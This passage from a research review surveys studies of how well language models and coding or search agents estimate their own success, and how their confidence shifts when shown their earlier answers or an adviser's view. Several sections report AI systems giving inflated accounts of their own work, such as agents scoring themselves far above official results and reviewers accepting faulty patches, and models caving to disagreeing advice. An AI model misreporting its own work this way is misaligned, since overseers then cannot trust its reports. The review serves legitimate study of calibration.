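| Trivia (22) | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
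| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |
| University (30) | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 |

People's average estimates fell after all three games. The chatbots' estimates rose in eight of ten cases, though two of the increases were tiny, and only Haiku's fell. Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, yet its estimate rose by more than four after it played.

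A rise can make an estimate more accurate. Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its trivia score before playing, so its higher estimate afterward was closer to the actual score. For the chatbots, the average gap between estimate and score was significantly larger after playing in six cases, smaller in three, and not significantly different in one. The players also rated each answer while playing, so inflated ratings of single answers may have carried over into their later estimates of their total scores.

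### Forecasts from newer models

The answer-free test would be hard to repeat on a current reasoning model, because the model could solve all ten questions in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) avoided this problem by setting the reasoning budget to zero. The researchers asked models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

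Forecasts on unsolved mathematics can be much further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its forecasts add up to about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than a constant forecast of 50% would get, though its AUROC was 0.714. These results show that models can be very overconfident before answering, but neither study compares the forecasts with ratings given after an attempt, so they don't test whether answering makes overconfidence worse.

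### Does answering get in the way?

Xu and colleagues suggest that answering interferes with self-assessment. In their account, a model that has to answer the questions reasons mostly about the answers and reports a typical confidence level regardless of difficulty. A model that only has to estimate its score can use all its reasoning for that task. They say the mechanism remains unclear.

Llama's apparent tendency to estimate "8 out of 10" in the quiz is consistent with a fallback, but it doesn't show that the effort of answering caused it. The quiz asks for ten answers and an estimate in one response, while the answer-free method uses separate prompts, so the conditions differ in more than timing. Xu and colleagues also found that models gave higher estimates when told to play an expert and lower ones when told to play a layman, with little change in accuracy. This shows that factors other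 than ability can affect confidence, but not that answering the questions is one of them.

Ownership bias is a rival explanation, since a model that takes the quiz judges its own answers, while a model in the answer-free condition has none to judge. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence in answers placed in the model's own turn. They inserted every answer option themselves, including ones the model would not have chosen. The model didn't answer the questions in either of their conditions, so the effort of answering can't explain the difference in confidence.

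Kale's results also count against a broad version of the interference account, because asking for the rating in a separate prompt after the answer usually didn't make the rating worse. If there is interference, it may come from answering and estimating in the same response.

A better test would have the model answer ten questions, then show it the questions and its answers in a new conversation and ask how many it got right. If these estimates were as good as the ones made without answering, that would suggest that answering and estimating at the same time interferes with the estimate. If they were as inflated as in the quiz, seeing the answers would be enough to inflate them. Moving the same answers into the user's turn would then show how much of the inflation came from the model treating the answers as its own.

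## Agents forecasting success before, during and after a long task

In Xu and colleagues' quizzes, models answered the questions and estimated their scores in one response, so answering and estimating could have interfered with each other. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks and had a separate agent make each estimate. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools to read files, run commands and edit code.

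GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. Each task asks for a *patch*, a set of changes to a project's code, and automatic tests decide whether the patch works. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. What it could see depended on the stage:

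- before: the task description and the original code
- during: the record of the attempt so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps
- after: the task description, the finished patch, and the code with the patch applied

The estimating agents could read and search the code but could not see the test results. The late estimate came from a reviewer that saw the finished patch but not the steps that produced it, so the estimate is closer to P(correct | question, answer) than to P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

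### Before the attempt and after the patch

| Model | Success rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

All six average estimates were far too high, and all six Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% estimate would get. Task difficulty probably explains part of this, as it did with the hard quizzes.

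Timing had no consistent effect on the averages. GPT's estimates were slightly higher after the patch and Claude's slightly lower. Gemini's fell by 22 points from an initial 99%, so asking early did not produce cautious forecasts. Estimates that close to 100% also leave almost no room to rank the tasks.

Estimates made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than those made after it for all three models, although the estimator had less information then. The evidence is thin, because the 95% intervals before and after the attempt overlap for both GPT (0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70) and Claude (0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67), and Gemini's two AUROCs differ by only 0.02. If timing made no difference, the early estimates would still score higher for all three models by chance about one time in eight, and probably more often, because the models attempted the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues call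 the pattern suggestive in their paper, but their abstract on the ICLR conference's website omits this caution and states that the early estimates discriminate better.

They suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one task, which involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success before the attempt. It identified the biggest risk as getting an exact setting name right for Chromium, the software underneath the browser, without an outside reference. After reading the patch, the reviewer gave 82% and judged that the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. A tidy patch might therefore hide a risk that was clear beforehand, though one chosen example can't be used to tell how often that happens.

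Early and late estimates might also be wrong in different ways, so combining them could help. Taking the higher estimate gave the best AUROC of any method for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but made overconfidence worse. Taking the lower estimate improved calibration compared with the ordinary review. Kaddour and colleagues say that when the two disagree, the more cautious estimate is usually correct. But when most tasks end in failure, the lower of almost any two estimates will usually be closer to the truth.

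### Confidence that falls whatever the outcome

The estimates made during the attempt fell as the work went on:

| Model | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Kaddour and colleagues call this drop in confidence "cold feet". It occurred in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, including successful ones. At every checkpoint, average confidence differed by no more than five points between runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed. Claude's confidence dropped further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A rule that stopped Claude's runs when confidence fell would have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failing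 one.

GPT's calibration improved anyway. Its ECE fell from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the last because its average estimate moved towards its 35% success rate. Claude's average estimate fell from above its 27% success rate to ten points below it. Gemini may be an exception because its AUROC rose to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, the rise could be due to chance.

An ideal forecaster's average estimate would stay the same during the attempt. Some of the fall may be due to the request's instruction to consider whether there were "signs of confusion", since the record of a long coding run probably contains errors and false starts even when the run ends well. The reviewer of the finished patch didn't see that record, which may be why Claude's average was 17% late in the run but 61% once the patch was done.

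### An agent rating its own run

Barkan and colleagues found that confidence often moved the other way when the agent doing the task rated itself. Besides the forecasts on short coding tasks described earlier, they ran ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call, they asked the agent in the same conversation how likely it was to resolve the issue, and after it submitted its work, they asked whether the issue was now resolved. The first estimate isn't quite a pre-answer one, because the agent had already made a tool call.

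All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each task. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first step in four of the ten models, all from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off. The models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

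The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence at first climbed faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, but confidence in the failing runs later caught up. Several Sonnet models then distinguished successes from failures significantly better when asked to reflect on the submitted work. So asking about a finished result may produce a better judgement than repeatedly asking the same kind of question during the work, even in one conversation.

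The two studies differ in too many ways to say why confidence fell in one and rose in the other. Kaddour and colleagues used an outside observer, harder tasks and different models, and their request drew attention to signs of trouble. Barkan and colleagues told the agents that good calibration was essential and that estimating well mattered more than succeeding.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experiencing failure makes models' forecasts more cautious. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its code worked and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving, and kept its earlier results in the conversation. After eight contracts, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts,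 which raised its profits, but its stated estimates fell much less.

### After the last change of direction

Confidence after the work was much more informative in Li, Yu and colleagues' *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), a study of research agents. Five open models, with 27 billion to about a trillion parameters, answered hard questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls. The questions came from an English and a Chinese test of finding obscure facts online, and from a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model tried every question eight times and gave a confidence level at each step.

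Halfway through a run, the agents' confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of about 0.60. The AUROC was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, then jumped to 0.85 at the end. Measures based on token probabilities did no better at the halfway point, and combining several measures didn't help either.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to what they call path switching. An agent often gives up one line of search and starts another, so its confidence halfway through can be about an approach it later drops. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches as it tried different combinations of the clues. The search it made at 55%, its lowest confidence, led it to the right man, and its confidence then rose to 95%.

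The researchers identified switches using a list of phrases such as "let me try a different approach", and found at least one switch in 87% of runs on the English fact-finding questions. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was under 0.15 in every combination of model and question set. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

But the main version of the experiment asked the agent how likely its current step was to find useful information, not how likely its final answer was to be correct. A confidence score can be accurate about the step and still predict the outcome badly. To check this, Li and colleagues asked one model directly about its final answer in two other ways, on the two fact-finding sets. Its confidence still predicted the outcome poorly until near the end, so the wording of the question is probably not the whole explanation.

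Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that confidence measured during a run can have a high AUROC because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. In recordings of a small agent doing text games and online shopping tasks, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had an AUROC of about 0.79 to 0.86. The agent's own confidence was near chance before training. After Hathidara trained it on the outcomes of live runs, the agent learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task was harder.

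Differences in question difficulty don't fully explain Li and colleagues' result. For one model, they grouped the questions by how many of its eight attempts at each question had succeeded. AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps later in the hard group, from 0.54 to 0.82 in the medium group, and from 0.57 to 0.77 in the easy group. Nearness to the end of the run is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the later measurement is always closer to the end. The last switch also can't be identified until the run has finished, so the finding is hard to use during the run.

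The gap was smaller for coding agents. Three of the models also worked on 89 command-line tasks, where their confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These agents changed direction less often, switching in half of the runs counted. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands make lasting changes to files, while an agent can abandon a web search without having to undo anything.

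These late figures are far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 for Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, perhaps because the command-line agents had run their commands and seen the results, while the reviewers could only read a patch that someone else had written. If so, asking early looked better in Kaddour and colleagues' study partly because the study used a weak form of late estimate. This is only a guess, since the tasks and models were different.

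Midway through a run, a separate monitor may predict an agent's success better than the agent's own confidence does. Li and colleagues used a newer model to monitor one agent's English fact-finding runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 against 0.81. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that an agent's internal activations predicted failure before its behaviour became comparably informative.

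### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer of a finished patch to search for bugs and cases the patch would mishandle, and then estimate the chance of success, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. Average estimates fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. These were all still too high, but ECE improved for every model.

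Asking the reviewer to look for bugs worked well on a task in the Open Library project, where a search was supposed to return an extra identifier. The one-line patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had found it consistent with the surrounding code and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

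Lowering confidence equally for every patch would also improve calibration when most patches fail, so a lower average doesn't show that the reviewer usually finds real faults. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far confidence fell for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

| Model | Fall, working patches | Fall, failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, bug search |
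|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount whether the patch had failed or succeeded, so the request made it more cautious but no better at spotting failures. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell further on the failed patches, as it would if they were finding real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

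If caution is all the request adds for GPT, simple arithmetic can do the same job. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the ordinary review, which converts each estimate x into

1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

where a and b are constants fitted to known outcomes. This cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

The ECE of 0.01 is probably lower than it would be on new tasks. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of tasks for fitting a and b. If the researchers fitted and tested them on the same 100 tasks, a tiny ECE was almost guaranteed. The usual fitting method makes the average converted estimate equal the actual success rate, and because GPT's estimates barely tracked its results, nearly all of the converted estimates would be close to 35%. If the researchers had instead fitted the formula on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, even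 a constant forecast would typically have an ECE of about 0.08, because the two halves would differ by chance. That is still much lower than 0.30, so their conclusion about GPT probably stands. Unlike the bug-search request, the formula needs a record of past successes and failures.

The bug search also averaged 23.4 steps per patch instead of 12.7 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, so any real improvement for Gemini and Claude could have come from reading the code for longer rather than from the instruction to be critical.

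### Reviews by newer models

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the effect of extra work by varying the effort setting while keeping the request the same. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches for Django, a tool for building websites. Every patch had passed the standard tests, but the researchers judged 55 wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models could write and run their own tests, and they accepted or rejected each patch instead of giving a probability.

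| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Most rejections of wrong patches named the actual defect, and higher effort added more rejections of this kind. Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones, a gap that a general increase in suspicion could not produce. They still accepted most of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may be reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not have required what the failing test checked.

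Other attempts to make reviewers more critical mostly made them more suspicious of correct and incorrect work alike. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), asking the older GPT-4o to explain its verdicts on a set of short Python problems cut the wrong solutions it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the correct solutions it rejected from 184 to 451. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers structured but unchecked evidence about 154 attempts by GPT-5.4. The reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. When the researchers chose the better of two evidence formats for each reviewer, five of the six improved on both counts with new attempts, and two made no mistakes. But the researchers say equally reliable checks are hard to produce without the official tests, which a reviewer wouldn't have in practice.

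Newer agents have also estimated their own scores on long tasks, but only after finishing, so the results can't show whether an earlier estimate would have been better. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their solutions on some cases, while others stayed hidden until the final scoring. After each run, the same model read the record in a separate call and forecast its score on the hidden cases. On average, the forecasts were 21 points too high. Actual scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the cases the agents could test, so the models may have assumed that their test results would carry over.

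Not every newer model overestimates its work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a computer program from scratch and then score their work from 0 to 100, and compared their scores with the official ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored under 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, often by more than ten points. For example, it gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. Its average official score was about 97, so it had almost no room to overestimate, much like the students who guessed slightly low on Moore and Healy's easy quizzes. On the hardest task, rebuilding the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol could both tell that the work had gone badly, but they still gave themselves about 70 when the real scores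 were 7 and 14.5.

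## Models shown or not shown their own answer, then given advice

An agent may overrate its finished work because the work looks convincing or because it is the agent's own. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask the same respondent about the same answer twice, once when the respondent remembers giving it and once when they don't. This is impossible with people because they remember an option they have just picked, and by the time they forget, their knowledge and mood may have changed too.

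A language model's only record of an earlier exchange is the transcript sent with the next request, which a researcher can edit. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to measure how a model's confidence changes when it is shown its own answer and when it is told that another model agrees or disagrees.

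### Two latitudes and an adviser

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Each of 2,000 questions named a city and offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong latitude was 50% above or below the right one. With that gap, the model got about 76% of such questions right.

After the model answered, the researchers sent a second request. It contained the question, the first answer, and a message about another model, and it let Gemma keep or change its answer. Three things varied:

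- the first answer was either visible or overwritten with "xx"
- the other model agreed, disagreed, or had its own answer overwritten with "xx"
- the other model's stated accuracy ran from 50% to 100% in steps of ten

That makes 36 versions, and Gemma answered every question in all of them. The researchers made up the adviser and wrote in whichever answer each condition required.

They never asked Gemma to state its confidence. Instead they computed it from the scores the model gave to the two answer letters, a form of token-probability confidence:

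confidence in option i = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

Here xᵢ is the score for option i, and τ is a constant called the temperature. With τ = 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities, which were too extreme. The researchers set τ to 3.3, which gave the lowest ECE on 40,000 other questions. This changes a raw probability of 0.99 to 0.80. The rescaled confidence had an ECE of 0.09, and its AUROC of 0.88 means it separated right answers from wrong ones well.

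This method also leaves no earlier rating in the transcript for Gemma to repeat. The researchers tracked confidence in the first answer even when the model switched to the other one.

### Seeing the answer, with no advice

Across all conditions, Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. The comparison is cleanest when the adviser's answer was hidden, because the second request then contained no evidence about the city. In those conditions, Gemma never switched when its own answer was visible, but switched about one time in eight when it was hidden, going by the reported averages. The researchers attributed such switches to randomness in how the model picks its words and to small differences in the prompt.

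Over- and underconfidence is measured as the average difference between the model's final confidence and an ideal forecaster's. Without advice, an ideal forecaster has no reason to change its mind, so the ideal is the model's first confidence. When Gemma's answer was hidden, its final confidence differed from its first by 0.001 on average, so asking twice barely changed its average confidence. When Gemma could see the letter it had chosen, its final confidence was 0.210 higher than its first on average.

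Gemma kept all its visible answers, so its accuracy can't have risen with its confidence. The rise might have corrected an initial confidence that was too low, but an ECE of 0.09 means the initial confidence was at most nine points too low on average, provided the calibration questions were like the test questions. If so, at least 12 of the 21 points were overconfidence.

A forecaster who is 75% confident could justifiably raise her confidence to 96% if an independent adviser with 89% accuracy agreed with her. Gemma's confidence rose by about this much when it saw its own answer, which contained only information it could have worked out again. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found gaps of a similar size when they moved answers from the user's turn to the model's.

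### Copying, context and ownership

The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after the human one. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues studied the same bias in agents that evaluate options, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. But a model might repeat a visible answer for more ordinary reasons, and Kumaran and colleagues tested three such reasons.

Gemma looked at the question again rather than simply copying the letter. The researchers tested this with a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. It rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases. The adviser may explain some of these, because it backed the planted answer in some versions and the figures average over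 all types of advice.

Another possible explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were there as well as the earlier answer. The model changed 33.2% of hidden answers and 17.2% of visible ones. The bias remained, though the gap of 16 percentage points was a little smaller than the original 19.

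In the last test, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size whose accuracy was unknown. Gemma then changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones, which is not a significant difference. Unlike Gemma, an ideal forecaster would give weight to seeing another model's answer, which is some evidence if that model is better than chance, but not to seeing its own earlier answer, which adds nothing to what it can already work out.

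This result suggests that a visible answer affects the model because the model treats it as its own. A newer study, *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), found no such dependence when the answer came with reasons. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions on which its answers were unstable, then had "another participant" push a tempting wrong option. When the model's earlier answer was not shown, 27.6% of its initially correct answers became wrong. Restoring its earlier reasoning and answer to the transcript reduced the effect of the advice by 22.3 points, and quoting the same text as someone else's worked solution reduced it by 22.2 points.

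Both results can be right, because another source's answer letter, without any working, gives a model no reason to prefer it, while a worked solution can persuade the model no matter who wrote it. The version of Ni's experiment closest to the Gemma experiment showed only another participant's final answer, but it lost about a fifth of its outputs to a length limit and was inconclusive. The two experiments also used different models and put the other source's answer in different places.

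### How far an adviser should move a forecaster

To judge the response to advice, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the model's first confidence and r the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees on a question with two options, either the model is right and the adviser wrong, or the reverse. The ideal confidence is the share of the first case:

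new confidence = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer to a two-choice question, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the probability of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If the adviser agrees, the same reasoning gives 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90.

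The formula puts confidence below one half only when p is less than r, so an ideal forecaster changes its answer when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the forecaster's own confidence, and never on the advice of someone who is right half the time.

This benchmark assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. Gemma's prompt described the adviser as trained on the same dataset, so one might expect their mistakes to overlap. If the overlap lowers the probability of each of the two cases above by 0.06, the ideal confidence after a disagreement is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69, so the adviser should have moved the model even less. *BASIL* (2025) applies a related Bayesian test to users' stated beliefs, measuring how far they shift a model's probabilities and how much error they add.

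### Gemma's reaction to disagreement

When its own answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after opposing advice by 2.58 times the ideal amount under Bayes' rule. After agreeing advice, it raised its confidence by 1.10 times the ideal amount. In the example, such a drop takes confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, so the model switches to an answer it should still have thought less likely. Such a rise takes confidence from 0.80 to 0.91, close to the ideal 0.90.

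The figure of 2.58 averages ratios from very different cases, so it shouldn't be read as a constant. When the adviser is no better than chance, the ideal change is zero and the ratio is undefined. When the adviser is very good, there is little room to overreact. If a model has 0.80 confidence in an answer and a 90% accurate adviser disagrees, even a fall to zero would be only 1.6 times the ideal drop.

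The confidence at which Gemma switched is better evidence because it involves no such division. The researchers used 10,000 questions per condition to find the initial confidence at which Gemma changed half of its answers after opposing advice, when those answers were hidden from it.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
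| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The ideal switching point equals the adviser's accuracy, so Gemma behaved as if a 50% adviser were right 77% of the time and a 70% adviser 96% of the time, even though the prompt described 50% as random chance. Gemma did use the stated accuracy, switching more often when it was higher, but it trusted the adviser far too much.

The researchers also emphasize how abruptly Gemma went from almost always switching to almost never switching. Part of the abruptness comes from the measurement, because the model picks its answers using the raw probabilities, which are more extreme than the rescaled ones. An option with a rescaled confidence of 0.60 has a raw probability of 0.79, so a modest difference in rescaled confidence produces a large difference in choices.

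Overreacting to disagreement is the opposite of what Talluri and colleagues found in people, who gave more weight to evidence that agreed with their choice. Kumaran and colleagues also distinguish it from sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whoever it is talking to. They expect sycophancy to make a model overreact to advice whether the advice agrees or disagrees with its answer.

But a model could produce this lopsided pattern without treating disagreement specially. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the effect of advice with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

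final log-odds = w × first log-odds + evidence from the advice

Under Bayes' rule, w = 1. Every measured value of w was below 1, and on arithmetic it ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to what they had already worked out. If w = 0.65 and the adviser's evidence counts 1.7 times as much as its stated accuracy warrants, in both directions, a confidence of 0.80 falls to 0.37 after disagreement and rises to 0.91 after agreement, the same as in the example above. Both errors lower the model's confidence when it disagrees with the adviser, but they nearly cancel when the two agree.

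Two of the results for Gemma don't fit the simplest form of this account. A model that always discounted its first confidence would have become less sure when it got no advice, and Gemma did not. Advice from an adviser at chance level provides no evidence, yet Gemma usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its first confidence was above 0.77. Gemma seems to have reacted to the disagreement itself, as well as to the adviser's stated accuracy.

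### Two errors that partly cancel

After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was on average 0.300 below the ideal when its answer was hidden and 0.086 above it when the answer was visible. The ideal is the same in both cases because it depends only on the first confidence and the adviser's accuracy. Showing Gemma its answer therefore raised confidence by 0.386, nearly twice as much as it did without advice.

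The larger effect doesn't need a separate explanation, because confidence had much more room to rise after opposing advice than it did without advice. Multiplying the odds by eight raises a confidence of 0.75 to 0.96, an increase of 0.21, but raises the 0.37 from the example to 0.82, an increase of 0.45. The model now keeps its answer, with more confidence than the ideal 0.63.

In the experiment, Gemma changed its answer after 85.0% of disagreements when that answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. The answer is always visible in an ordinary conversation, so someone testing Gemma that way would find that it keeps its answer slightly too often, and might miss that it also gives too much weight to opposing advice. Training it to stop favouring its own answers, without changing how it treats advice, could make its confidence less accurate after a disagreement.

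Gemma may also have judged individual cases badly despite its good average, because positive and negative errors cancel in this score. A model that is far too confident on some questions and far too doubtful on others can still score near zero.

### Other models, other questions

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Gemma 3 27B and with GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, they made the two latitudes much closer together. The table gives average final confidence minus the ideal.

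| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agreeing | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agreeing | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

All three models became too confident when they could see their own answer, and too doubtful when it was hidden and the advice disagreed with it. With the answer hidden, disagreement lowered confidence by 3.40 times the ideal amount in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 times in GPT-4o. The two errors did not cancel out in GPT-4o, which changed its answer after 83.8% of disagreements when it could see the answer and 87.9% when it could not.

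GPT-4o's first row shows that with its answer hidden and no advice, it lost 15 points of confidence and changed 35.2% of its answers. About half of the 0.312 shortfall after opposing advice was therefore present without any advice. Perhaps the message that its answer had become "xx", and that it could change it, lowered its confidence. For this model, hiding the answer may do more than remove a memory, which is a problem for the method.

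The researchers could observe only choices, not confidence, for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It changed its answer 42.6% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% of the time when that answer was visible.

Unlike the other models, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). The adviser's stated accuracy made no significant difference. Because the model was near chance on latitudes, the researchers instead asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8, and it got 74.2% right. The result suggests that the model couldn't use advice properly, which it would need to do before it could overweight it.

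The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma extended beyond latitudes. On factual questions with four options, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted final confidence from first confidence, the advice, and whether the model saw its own answer. Seeing the answer roughly quadrupled the odds, and opposing advice again had more influence than agreeing advice. The regression also closely predicted the model's confidence on multiple-choice maths problems it had not been fitted to.

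### Hiding answers from newer models

All the models in that study date from early 2025 or earlier. Later experiments have used the hidden-answer method or advisers with a stated accuracy, but none has repeated the whole design.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, put four open models in a staged discussion. They used two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and kept only those the model had answered correctly on its own. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer. The model gave its final answer with its first answer visible, with its first answer replaced by the words "answer submitted", or with no earlier answer in the discussion. The table shows how often it gave the group's answer.

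| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

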